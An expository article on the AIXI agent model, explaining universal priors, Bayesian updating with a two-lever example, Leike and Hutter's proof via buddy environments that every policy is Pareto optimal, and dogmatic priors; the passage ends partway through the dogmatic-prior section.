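# Bad universal priors and the triviality of Pareto optimality for AIXI

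## AIXI and the universal prior

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act in an unknown environment, assuming only that some program could describe that environment. Marcus Hutter introduced the model in 2000 and gave it a full treatment in a 2005 book. It combines Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, a method for predicting any computable sequence of data, with the rule from sequential decision theory that an agent should take the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, even in principle, so researchers use it as a reference point for what an agent would do with unlimited computing power.

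For some years, AIXI also seemed to be the best possible agent in several precise senses. Then Hutter himself took back most of these claims in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), written with Jan Leike. They proved that every policy is optimal in one of these senses, and that optimality in others depends on the "universal prior", the weights that the agent gives to possible environments before it has seen anything. The theory leaves the choice of this prior open.

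### The agent, the environment and the value of a policy

At each time step $t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment then returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a robot as an example. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

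The history $h$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. The agent does not know the true environment $\mu$.

Most work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. AIXI's setting drops this assumption. An environment may react at step one million to something the agent did at step three, hide most of its state, or contain traps, which are regions where the agent loses reward it can never recover. The setting is still simplified in that the agent stands outside the environment and affects it only through its actions. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025),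 in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call such agents "decoupled" and extend AIXI to agents that also predict their own actions as part of the world. The 2015 results concern the decoupled model.

A sum of rewards over an endless future can be infinite. To avoid this the agent multiplies the reward at step $k$ by a discount $\gamma_k \ge 0$, and the discounts must have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the discount weight that remains from step $t$ on, $\gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots$. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, after a history $h$ of $t-1$ steps, is the expected discounted reward from then on:

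$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h\Big]$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. The value is 1 in heaven, an environment where the reward is always 1, and 0 in hell, where the reward is always 0. The optimal value $V^*_\nu(h)$ is the highest value any policy can achieve from $h$, and a policy is optimal in $\nu$ if it achieves that value after every history. Because the sets of actions and percepts are finite and rewards are bounded, every environment has at least one optimal policy.

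How far ahead the agent plans depends on the discount. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$, the horizon is constant, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 459 steps. Under $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$ it grows with the agent's age, to about $99t$ steps at time $t$. For an agent with a finite lifetime $m$, the discount is zero after step $m$.

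### Which environments the agent considers

The candidates are all "lower semicomputable chronological conditional semimeasures", a forbidding name in which every word has a job.

"Conditional" means that $\nu$ takes the actions as input and assigns probabilities only to percepts. The notation $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the probability of the first $t$ percepts if the agent takes the first $t$ actions. "Chronological" means that percepts up to step $t$ do not depend on actions after step $t$. In a "semimeasure", the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, though Leike and Hutter regard it mainly as a technical device and do not rely on this interpretation.

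A probability is lower semicomputable if some program can print a rising sequence of fractions that approaches it, even if there is no way to tell how close the sequence has come. It is computable if another program can also print a falling sequence that approaches it, because one can then run both programs until the two fractions are as close as desired.

The looser requirement makes it possible to list all the candidate environments. Each corresponds to a Turing machine that reads random bits and the agent's actions and writes percepts, and Turing machines can be enumerated. Some of these machines eventually stop writing, and no general procedure can find and remove them, so the class must include semimeasures. It also contains every computable environment. Leike notes that the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, so it is a mild assumption that the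 true environment is in the class.

### The universal mixture and the definition of AIXI

A universal Turing machine $U$ can run every program. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and halt. The complexity $K(\nu)$ of an environment $\nu$ is that of its index in the list of all candidates.

A universal prior gives every environment $\nu$ in the class a weight $w_\nu > 0$, and the weights add up to at most 1. The universal mixture $\xi$ is the weighted average:

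$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

The usual choice of weight is $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 30 bits has about a millionth of the weight of one with 10 bits. The prior therefore favors simpler environments, in line with Ockham's razor, while giving every candidate a positive weight.

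There is a second construction, which does without an explicit list. Give $U$ the agent's actions on one tape and fair coin flips on another, and ask how probable it is that the output begins with the percepts $e_{1:t}$. A run of coin flips begins with a particular program $p$ of length $|p|$ with probability $2^{-|p|}$, hence

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:t})\text{ begins with }e_{1:t}} 2^{-|p|}$$

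Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter showed in 2011 that the two constructions are equivalent, although they may give different numbers for the same machine. The second is useful for building an unusual prior, because changing the machine changes the prior directly.

AIXI is a policy that is optimal in $\xi$. For an agent with lifetime $m$ the action at step $t$ is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(\gamma_t r_t + \dots + \gamma_m r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

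The formula describes a search through a tree of possible futures. At each future step, the agent takes the best action and averages over the percepts it might receive, with probabilities from $\xi$. For an infinite horizon, $m$ tends to infinity.

This definition allows any choice among actions that tie for the best. It also leaves open the choice of the machine $U$, which matters more because $U$ determines which programs are short, and therefore the weights, the mixture and the behaviour. So there is one AIXI, up to ties, for each universal mixture.

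### A Bayesian update over two environments

After a history the agent's weight for each environment changes by Bayes' rule. The new weight is the old one times the probability that the environment gave to the percepts so far, divided by the probability that the mixture gave to them:

$$w_\nu(h) = w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}$$

Two environments are enough to illustrate the rule, though the full class is infinite. Suppose there are two levers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Lever $\beta$ always gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments. Lever $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1 with probability one quarter in $\nu_1$ and three quarters in $\nu_2$, and otherwise gives 0. On the machine used here, the program for $\nu_1$ is two bits shorter, so the prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of $\nu_1$, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

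Before the first pull, the expected reward of $\alpha$ is $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.35$. If the agent pulls $\alpha$ and receives a reward of 1, the weight of $\nu_1$ becomes $0.8 \times 0.25 / 0.35$, or 4/7, and that of $\nu_2$ becomes 3/7. Each reward of 1 from $\alpha$ divides the odds for $\nu_1$ by three, and each reward of 0 multiplies them by three.

| Payouts from α, no failures | Odds ν₁ : ν₂ | Weight of ν₂ | Expected reward of α |
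|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 : 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 4 : 3 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 4 : 9 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Two payouts in a row are enough to make $\alpha$ look better than the certain 0.5 from $\beta$. The two-bit prior advantage of $\nu_1$ therefore disappears quickly if the agent pulls $\alpha$.

### Why a predictor can live with a bad machine

The worry that everything hangs on $U$ is an old one, and for complexity and prediction it has a good answer. Take two universal machines $U$ and $U'$. Since $U$ can run every program, it can run a compiler, a program of some length $c$ that makes $U$ behave like $U'$. Put the compiler in front of the shortest program for $x$ on $U'$, and the result is a program for $x$ on $U$. Therefore

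$$K_U(x) \le K_{U'}(x) + c \quad\text{for every } x$$

and the same holds in the other direction with another constant. This is the invariance theorem. The compiler size $c$ depends on the two machines and not on $x$. In terms of weights, a change of machine can lower $2^{-K(\nu)}$ by a factor of at most $2^c$, for all environments alike.

Solomonoff's predictor $M$ is the universal mixture without actions. It reads a sequence symbol by symbol and gives a probability for the next one. Suppose a computable distribution $\mu$ generates a sequence of zeros and ones. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the squared errors of $M$, summed over all time, have a finite expectation. In the form that appears in *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*, the bound is

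$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)+O(1)$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the sequence before step $t$ and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on $\mu$. An infinite sum of squares can stay finite only if the errors shrink to zero, so $M$ converges to the true probabilities, with probability 1.

A mixture that gives the true distribution $\mu$ weight $w_\mu$ never assigns any data less than $w_\mu$ times their true probability. The total divergence between the true and predicted probabilities (the expected logarithm of their ratio, summed over all steps) is therefore at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, as *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* explains. With $w_\mu = 2^{-K(\mu)}$, this bound is $K(\mu)\ln 2$. The squared error at each step is at most half the divergence, so the total expected squared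 error is at most $\frac{1}{2}K(\mu)\ln 2$.

Each bit of complexity therefore adds about 0.35 to the bound. Ignoring the constant, the bound for a source with $K(\mu) = 100$ is about 35. A prediction that is off by more than 0.1 uses up at least 0.01 of this, so the expected number of such predictions over all time is less than 3,500. If a different machine needs another 1,000 bits to describe the same source, the bound rises to about 381 and the expected number of bad predictions is at most about 38,100. For a deterministic sequence generated by a program of length $|p|$, a bound in Leike implies that the predictor guesses wrongly at most about $1.4\,|p|$ times.

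None of this guarantees good predictions in the short term. The compiler can be enormous, and Leike is explicit that the constant rules out any finite-time guarantee that holds for all machines at once. But a terrible machine adds only a finite amount of prediction error. After that, the predictor does as well as any other, because it sees the next symbol whatever it forecast, and the data eventually count against every wrong hypothesis.

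### What changes when the agent acts

An agent's data depend on its actions. In the lever example, $\beta$ looks better at the outset, 0.50 against 0.35. Pulling $\beta$ yields no information, because it behaves the same in both environments, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 as long as the agent doesn't pull $\alpha$.

An agent that counts only the next reward will therefore pull $\beta$ forever. A more patient agent has a reason to try $\alpha$, since a run of successes would be evidence for $\nu_2$ and so for higher rewards from then on. The obvious trial is to pull $\alpha$ until failures outnumber successes, then pull $\beta$ forever. With geometric discounting, this trial has the same expected value as always pulling $\beta$ when $\gamma = 33/37$, about 0.89. For smaller $\gamma$, the Bayes-optimal policy (the policy with the highest value in the mixture) never pulls $\alpha$. Such an agent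 need not be especially short-sighted. At $\gamma = 0.85$, the next 19 steps carry 95 per cent of the discount weight. If the true environment is $\nu_2$, the agent's value stays at 0.50, when it could have been 0.75.

Its predictions, meanwhile, are perfect. It expects 0.50 per step and receives 0.50 per step. This is an instance of a theorem about on-policy convergence, that is, convergence for the policy the agent actually follows. For every policy $\pi$ and every true environment $\mu$ in the class,

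$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h) \to 0$$

with probability 1 as the history $h$ grows, if $\pi$ produces the actions in $h$. Hutter had a weaker version in his 2005 book, with convergence on average, and Leike proves the stronger one. The proof starts from the same fact as Solomonoff's bound: $\xi$ never gives any course of events less than $w_\mu$ times its true probability. By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins from 1962, forecasts of the whole future under $\xi$ and under $\mu$ must then come together. A value is just the expectation, under such a forecast, of a number between 0 and 1, so the two values come together too.

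The theorem covers one policy at a time, and $V^\pi_\mu$ may be far below the optimal value $V^*_\mu$, so another policy $\tilde\pi$ may do much better in the true environment. If the mixture assigns $\tilde\pi$ too low a value, the agent has no reason to follow it and so collects no evidence that would correct the mistake. AIXI's mixture contains far more than two environments, and AIXI explores whenever the expected gain in later reward outweighs the reward it expects to lose by exploring. But it doesn't explore everything, and the prior determines where it stops.

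The choice of machine therefore matters more for an agent than for a predictor. Keep $\gamma = 0.85$ and $\nu_2$ as the truth, but suppose the machine gives $\nu_2$ the program that is two bits shorter. The odds are now 1 to 4, the expected reward of $\alpha$ is 0.65, and the agent starts with $\alpha$. With probability 26/27 it never abandons $\alpha$. For a predictor, a shift of four bits in relative program length raises the bound on total squared error by at most 1.4, once. For the agent with the levers, the same shift nearly always determines whether the expected reward is 0.50 or 0.75 at every step, forever. Leike and Hutter conclude more generally that AIXI can have no counterpart to the invariance theorem, and they support this with priors far more damaging than the one in this example.

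By 2005, the case for AIXI as an optimal agent looked strong. It rested on three theorems about Bayesian agents in general, which Hutter had proved in 2002 in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. It is also balanced Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy has a higher prior-weighted average value over all environments. And by the self-optimizing theorem, if some policy's average reward approaches the best attainable in every environment of a class, then so does that of the Bayes-optimal policy for that class.

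## Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality is an idea from economics. A distribution of goods is Pareto optimal if nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. This condition is easy to meet. Even a distribution in which one person owns everything is Pareto optimal, because any change would leave the owner worse off. In the theory of general agents, environments take the place of people.

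Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a class of environments. A policy $\tilde\pi$ dominates a policy $\pi$ in $\mathcal{M}$ if

$$V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu \ge V^{\pi}_\nu \ \text{ for every } \nu\in\mathcal{M} \quad\text{and}\quad V^{\tilde\pi}_\rho > V^{\pi}_\rho \ \text{ for at least one } \rho\in\mathcal{M}$$

where all values are those at the start, before any history. A policy is Pareto optimal in $\mathcal{M}$ if no policy dominates it. The definition never adds up values from different environments, so it needs no prior. That makes it an attractive test for an agent whose designer has no idea how likely each environment is.

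### Hutter's proof that AIXI passes

The proof that Hutter gave in 2002 takes one line. It rests on the fact that a policy's value in a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the environments that make up the mixture. Suppose some policy $\tilde\pi$ dominated AIXI's policy $\pi_\xi$. Then

$$V^{\tilde\pi}_{\xi}=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu} \;>\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^{\pi_\xi}_{\nu}=V^{\pi_\xi}_{\xi}$$

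The inequality is strict because every weight is positive and $\tilde\pi$ has a higher value than $\pi_\xi$ in $\rho$ and no lower value in any other environment. But $\pi_\xi$ has the highest value in $\xi$ by definition, so $\tilde\pi$ cannot exist.

Little of this argument is specific to AIXI. It works for any countable class of environments and any positive weights with a finite sum, so every Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal, however odd its prior. This alone might make one suspicious of Pareto optimality as a criterion.

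Hutter claimed only that Pareto optimality is "a necessary condition for an agent aiming to be optimal", and he noted that in practice one might gladly accept a small loss in a few environments for a large gain in many. He therefore also proved balanced Pareto optimality, which uses the environments' weights to limit such trades. If a rival does worse than AIXI in only one environment, by 0.0001, it can gain at most about 0.1 in an environment whose program is ten bits longer. But this limit is only as meaningful as the weights, and plain Pareto optimality was supposed to do without them.

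### The buddy environment

Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all lower semicomputable environments. The result covers a policy that repeats a single action forever, as well as AIXI's opposite, the policy that minimises expected reward in the universal mixture.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some deterministic policy $\tilde\pi$ dominates an arbitrary deterministic policy $\pi$. Their values then differ in some environment $\rho$, so they must choose different actions after some history that both could produce. Let $h'$ be a shortest such history, ending just before step $k$.

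The policies are indistinguishable up to step $k$, so their values in any environment can differ by at most $\Gamma_k/\Gamma_1$, the share of the discount weight that remains from step $k$ on. Since their values do differ in $\rho$, this share must be positive.

Now build an environment $\mu$ especially for this pair of policies. Before step $k$ it replays the percepts in $h'$. At step $k$ the agent's action decides everything that follows:

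$$r_t=\begin{cases} r'_t & \text{if } t<k\\ 1 & \text{if } t\ge k \text{ and } a_k=\pi(h')\\ 0 & \text{if } t\ge k \text{ and } a_k\ne\pi(h')\end{cases}$$

Here $r'_t$ is the reward at step $t$ in $h'$. Both policies take the actions in $h'$, because either could have produced it, and both collect the same rewards until step $k$. Then $\pi$ goes to heaven and $\tilde\pi$ goes to hell. The difference in value is

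$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}-V^{\tilde\pi}_{\mu}=\frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1}>0$$

So $\tilde\pi$ does worse than $\pi$ in $\mu$. Since $\mu$ belongs to the class, $\tilde\pi$ does not dominate $\pi$. Leike and Hutter call $\mu$ a "buddy environment" of $\pi$.

Suppose $\pi$ always pulls lever $\alpha$, while the rival pulls $\alpha$ twice and then $\beta$ forever. They first differ at step 3. If both replayed rewards are 0.5 and the discount is $\gamma = 0.9$, the first two steps carry 0.19 of the discount weight and all later steps carry $0.9^2 = 0.81$. In the buddy environment, $\pi$ has a value of $0.5\times 0.19+0.81=0.905$ and the rival has a value of $0.5\times 0.19=0.095$, a difference of 0.81.

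The margin in the buddy environment equals the largest difference in value that two policies can have in any environment if they first diverge at this point. The rival therefore loses at least as much in the buddy environment as it gains in any other single environment.

### Why the environment is computable

Most policies are incomputable, because there are uncountably many policies and only countably many programs. AIXI itself is incomputable. It might therefore seem hard to build a computable environment that favours an incomputable policy.

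For a computable policy $\pi$, there is an even simpler proof. Let the environment draw percepts at random for as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do, and give reward 0 forever after the first departure. Every history that $\pi$ could produce then has positive probability, and departing from $\pi$ always lowers the expected reward, so $\pi$ is the best policy in this environment and no policy can dominate it. But the environment has to compute what $\pi$ would do after each history. If $\pi$ is incomputable, so is the environment, which may then fall outside the class of environments being considered.

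The buddy environment avoids this because it depends on only one of $\pi$'s decisions. Its program contains a finite list of percepts and a single action, $\pi(h')$, and any finite list fits into a program. There may be no method for finding out which action $\pi(h')$ is, but with two levers there are only two candidate programs, one that rewards $\alpha$ after $h'$ and one that rewards $\beta$. Both are in the class, and one of them is the buddy environment.

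Rivals that first differ from $\pi$ after different histories need different buddy environments, so no single environment rules out every rival. One environment for each finite history and each action that might follow it is enough, and this countable collection works for every policy.

These environments are also very simple. Leike and Hutter note that each is a finite-state partially observable Markov decision process, meaning that it has finitely many hidden states and that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. For a split at step 3, five states are enough, one for each of the first three steps plus heaven and hell. Pareto optimality is therefore trivial even in classes far smaller than AIXI's.

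### Policies that randomise

A policy $\pi$ may also choose its actions at random, taking action $a$ after history $h$ with probability $\pi(a\mid h)$. In his 2016 thesis, Leike extended the theorem to these random policies, and to any class of environments that contains all computable environments whose probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose again that $\tilde\pi$ dominates $\pi$, and let $h'$ be a shortest history that both policies could produce and after which their action probabilities differ. Each policy's action probabilities sum to 1, so after $h'$ $\pi$ must take some action $\alpha$ with higher probability than $\tilde\pi$ does. The buddy environment gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\alpha$ after $h'$.

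The environment in the thesis needs a repair to cover randomising policies. It replays the percepts of $h'$ whatever the agent does before step $k$, and its later rewards depend only on the action at step $k$. This works for deterministic policies, which are certain to take the actions in $h'$. A randomising policy may take other actions and reach step $k$ with a different history, where its action probabilities may be quite different.

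Suppose both policies toss a fair coin to choose between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at the first step. Afterwards $\pi$ repeats its first action forever, and $\tilde\pi$ switches to the other action forever. Let $h'$ be a first step with action $\alpha$, after which $\pi$ plays $\alpha$ and $\tilde\pi$ plays $\beta$. The environment as printed gives reward 1 forever to any agent that plays $\alpha$ at step 2. $\pi$ does this half the time, when it starts with $\alpha$, and $\tilde\pi$ does it half the time, when it starts with $\beta$. The two policies therefore have equal value in this environment, so it does not refute dominance.

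The remedy is to let the environment check the earlier actions too, and pay 0 forever from the first one that differs from $h'$. Let $q$ be the probability that $\pi$ takes all the actions in $h'$ when it sees the percepts in $h'$. It is the same for $\tilde\pi$, because the policies agree until step $k$. For the same reason they are equally likely to slip at each earlier step, so the penalty for slipping costs both the same. What remains is

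$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}-V^{\tilde\pi}_{\mu}=q\,\big(\pi(\alpha\mid h')-\tilde\pi(\alpha\mid h')\big)\,\frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1}>0$$

In the coin example with a discount of 0.9, this is $0.5\times 1\times 0.9=0.45$ in favour of $\pi$, and the theorem holds.

### What the theorem requires

The proof assumes that the possible percepts include one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. It would work with any two different rewards, but with a smaller margin. The proof also needs some discount weight to remain at the split. This holds whenever a rival policy dominates $\pi$, because two policies that differ only after the agent's lifetime is over have the same value in every environment.

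The demanding assumption is that the class contains the buddy environments. These do not need heaven and hell. An environment could replay $h'$, give a reward of 1 or 0 at step $k$ alone, and then give the same reward at every later step whatever the agent does, so that no mistake does lasting damage. With a discount of 0.9 and a split at step 3, $\pi$ would still have the higher value, by 0.081. The proof works because the reward for an action after one history can be entirely unrelated to the rewards after every other history.

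In a class where rewards are related in this way, Pareto optimality can rule policies out. One such class contains the two lever environments from the Bayesian example, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, where $\beta$ always gives a reward of 0.5 and only the odds on $\alpha$ differ. There are no traps, since an agent can change levers at any time.

Two learners both pull $\alpha$ once. The sensible learner stays with $\alpha$ forever if it gave a reward and switches to $\beta$ forever if it didn't. The perverse learner does the reverse. The table gives their values with a discount of 0.9.

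| Environment | Sensible learner | Perverse learner |
|---|---|---|
| ν₁: α pays one time in four | 0.419 | 0.306 |
| ν₂: α pays three times in four | 0.694 | 0.581 |
| Added environment: the first pull pays 1, then β leads to heaven and α to hell | 0.100 | 1.000 |

In the class containing only $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, the sensible learner dominates the perverse one, with a lead of about 0.11 in each environment. The perverse learner is therefore not Pareto optimal, which seems right. Adding the environment in the last row ends this dominance.

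The added environment is not enough to make the perverse learner Pareto optimal. A rival policy could start by pulling $\alpha$. If that pays out, it pulls $\beta$ once and then returns to $\alpha$ for good; if it fails, it switches to $\beta$ for good. This policy also reaches heaven in the added environment and does better than the perverse learner in $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, so it dominates the perverse learner. Preventing this requires another buddy environment, such as one where the first pull pays nothing and staying with $\alpha$ then leads to heaven. AIXI's class already contains all of these environments.

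The claim that AIXI is Pareto optimal is still true and still appears in print. Meulemans and colleagues count it among the "nice optimality results" for AIXI, though they also warn that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) likewise describes the classical agent as Pareto optimal. In AIXI's own environment class, an agent that always takes the same action is Pareto optimal too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states more carefully that other agents may earn more reward than AIXI in particular environments, but that none has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior.

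### Admissible estimators and free lunches

Statisticians have used the same criterion since the 1940s, which they call admissibility. A statistical procedure's risk is its expected loss, which depends on the unknown truth. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure has a risk at least as low for every possible truth and lower for some truth. Pareto optimality is this condition applied to policies, with environments in place of truths and value in place of risk, except that higher value is better whereas lower risk is better.

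Abraham Wald proved in his complete class theorem that, under fairly general conditions, every admissible procedure is either Bayes-optimal for some prior or a limit of such procedures. Hutter proved a result in the other direction, that Bayes-optimal policies are admissible. If something like Wald's theorem carries over to general agents, then in a class where every policy is admissible, every policy should also be optimal for some prior, or nearly so. Leike and Hutter come close to confirming this with their bad priors.

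In statistics, though, admissibility can rule out even an obvious estimate. Suppose we measure several unknown quantities once each, with independent normal errors of variance 1. The obvious estimate is the measurements themselves. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that for three or more quantities this estimate is inadmissible if the loss is the total squared error. Shrinking all the measurements towards zero, by an amount that depends on their combined size, gives a lower risk whatever the true values are. For ten quantities, the obvious estimate always has a risk of 10. The estimator that Stein later published with Willard James has a risk of 2 if all ten quantities are zero, and its risk rises towards 10, without reaching it, as they move away from zero.

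Hutter's argument does not apply to the obvious estimate, because that estimate is what a Bayesian would report under a flat prior over all possible truths, and the weights of such a prior do not have a finite sum.

Some bad estimators are admissible too. Always answering "seven", whatever the data, is an admissible way to estimate a single quantity, because no other estimator has zero risk when the true value is seven. That true value plays much the same role as a buddy environment, but it makes only this constant estimator admissible. No true value does the same for the obvious estimate in Stein's problem. The statistician knows that the loss is squared error whatever the true value, whereas a general agent has to learn what earns reward, because the rewards are part of the unknown environment. Stein could not have beaten the obvious estimate if he had needed to do so under every computable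 scoring rule, because some of those rules penalize any answer other than the raw measurements.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* called Leike and Hutter's results another application of David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems. The comparison is loose for the Pareto theorem. In the best-known no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert published with William Macready in 1997, any two search algorithms that never try the same point twice perform equally well on average over all possible functions on a finite space, if every function has equal weight. The Pareto theorem establishes only that if two policies' values differ anywhere, each is better in some environment, so neither can be ahead under every prior. Their averages can still differ. If the three environments in the table have weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the sensible learner averages 0.55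 and the perverse one 0.45. Equal weights are also impossible for AIXI's class of environments, because the class is infinite and the weights must have a finite sum.

### Are buddy environments unfair?

The proof may seem unfair because the buddy environment appears to reward $\pi$ just for being $\pi$, and any policy can pass a test tailored to it.

Decision theorists have had a similar argument over Newcomb's problem. Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to also take a second box containing 1,000 dollars. People who recommend taking both boxes have complained that the problem punishes rational agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) with an informal definition of a fair problem: the agent's beliefs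 are accurate, and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. A predictor that scanned the agent's brain and fined it for following a particular decision theory would be unfair. Newcomb's predictor is fair because it treats everyone who takes one box the same way, whatever their reasons.

Buddy environments satisfy the condition on behaviour. An environment receives only the agent's actions, so its response cannot depend on how the agent chose them. In the lever example with a split at step 3, every agent that pulls $\alpha$ three times goes to heaven, whether it is AIXI or a lookup table.

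The condition on beliefs doesn't support the objection either. An agent that knew it was in this environment would pull $\alpha$ and collect the reward. The rival fails because it doesn't know this and couldn't have found out in the first two steps. Its failure is bad luck, like cutting the wrong wire of a bomb when you have to choose between red and blue without a diagram.

The definition may be too generous, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a difficulty with it. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The original always loses, which seems unfair, even though the punishment depends only on the action. They suggest comparing agents on matched games, where each is punished for acting like itself, but they know of no principled way to match games in general.

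The match for a buddy environment is easy to construct. A buddy environment specifies only one history and one rewarded action, not a copy of any policy, so it is a buddy to every policy that takes this action after this history and an enemy to every policy that would reach the history and act differently. With two levers, swapping heaven and hell gives the match, which is also in the class and has a program of nearly the same length. In the lever example, $\pi$ wins by 0.81 in one environment and loses by 0.81 in the other, which is a draw if both count equally.

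The objection that such environments are far-fetched is stronger, but Pareto optimality cannot take it into account, because an environment with a weight of $2^{-1000}$ blocks dominance just as well as the most probable one does. Excluding environments with long programs would not solve the problem, because some buddies have very short ones. For example, an environment in which the first action decides everything is about as simple as an environment with a choice can be. Making these environments count for less requires specifying how much less, which means choosing a prior.

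## Priors that make AIXI follow any chosen policy

A universal prior only has to give every environment a positive weight, with the weights summing to at most 1. A designer could therefore put 99 per cent of the weight on a single environment and spread the rest over all the others. Leike and Hutter use this freedom to build priors that make AIXI follow almost any chosen policy, without changing AIXI's definition.

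### The dogmatic prior

Start with a computable, deterministic policy $\pi$, a universal mixture $\xi$ and a small number $\varepsilon > 0$. From these, build an environment $\nu$ that compares each of the agent's actions with the one $\pi$ would take. As long as they agree, $\nu$ produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$. From the first disagreement on, it gives observation 0 and reward 0 forever:

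$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\begin{cases}\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) & \text{if the agent has followed }\pi\text{ up to step }t\\ \xi(e_{<k}\,\|\,a_{<k}) & \text{if it first departed at step }k\le t\text{ and }e_k=\dots=e_t=(0,0)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The policy $\pi$ must be computable because the program for $\nu$ has to compute what $\pi$ would do. The simple proof that computable policies are Pareto optimal used a similar environment with random percepts. The construction here depends on drawing the percepts from $\xi$ instead.

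The new mixture combines $\nu$ with the old one:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Since $\xi$ gives every environment in the class a positive weight, $\xi'$ does too, so $\xi'$ is a universal mixture and any policy that is optimal in it is an AIXI by definition. The two weights add up to less than 1, but only their ratio affects what the agent does. Normalized, they are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent starts out about 99.0 per cent sure that deviating from $\pi$ leads to hell. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, because the threat of hell makes AIXI follow $\pi$ as if it were an ideology.

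One would expect experience to wear such a belief down. But suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ throughout a history $h$. Then $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$ by construction, and Bayes' rule gives $\nu$ the share

$$\frac{\frac12\,\nu(h)}{\frac12\,\nu(h)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

which is exactly what it was at the start. The evidence cancels because both hypotheses predicted it equally well. They disagree only about what happens after a departure from $\pi$, and the agent has never departed.

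The agent still learns about everything else. The mixture $\xi$ is a weighted average of environments, and $\nu$ is the average of their twins with the same weights. Each twin behaves like the original environment until the agent leaves $\pi$, then turns into hell. So $\xi'$ contains each environment together with a twin that has $1/\varepsilon$ times its weight. Evidence gathered while following $\pi$ can shift weight between pairs but not within a pair.

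The two levers from the Bayesian example illustrate this, again with prior odds of 4 to 1 for $\nu_1$. Let the dogma be "always pull $\alpha$", with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and suppose that 16 pulls of $\alpha$ have produced 4 payouts, the expected number in $\nu_1$.

| Environment | Weight at the start | Weight after 16 pulls, 4 payouts |
|---|---|---|
| ν₁ | 0.0079 | 0.0099 |
| ν₁ until the agent pulls β, then hell | 0.7921 | 0.9901 |
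| ν₂ | 0.0020 | 0.0000004 |
| ν₂ until the agent pulls β, then hell | 0.1980 | 0.00004 |

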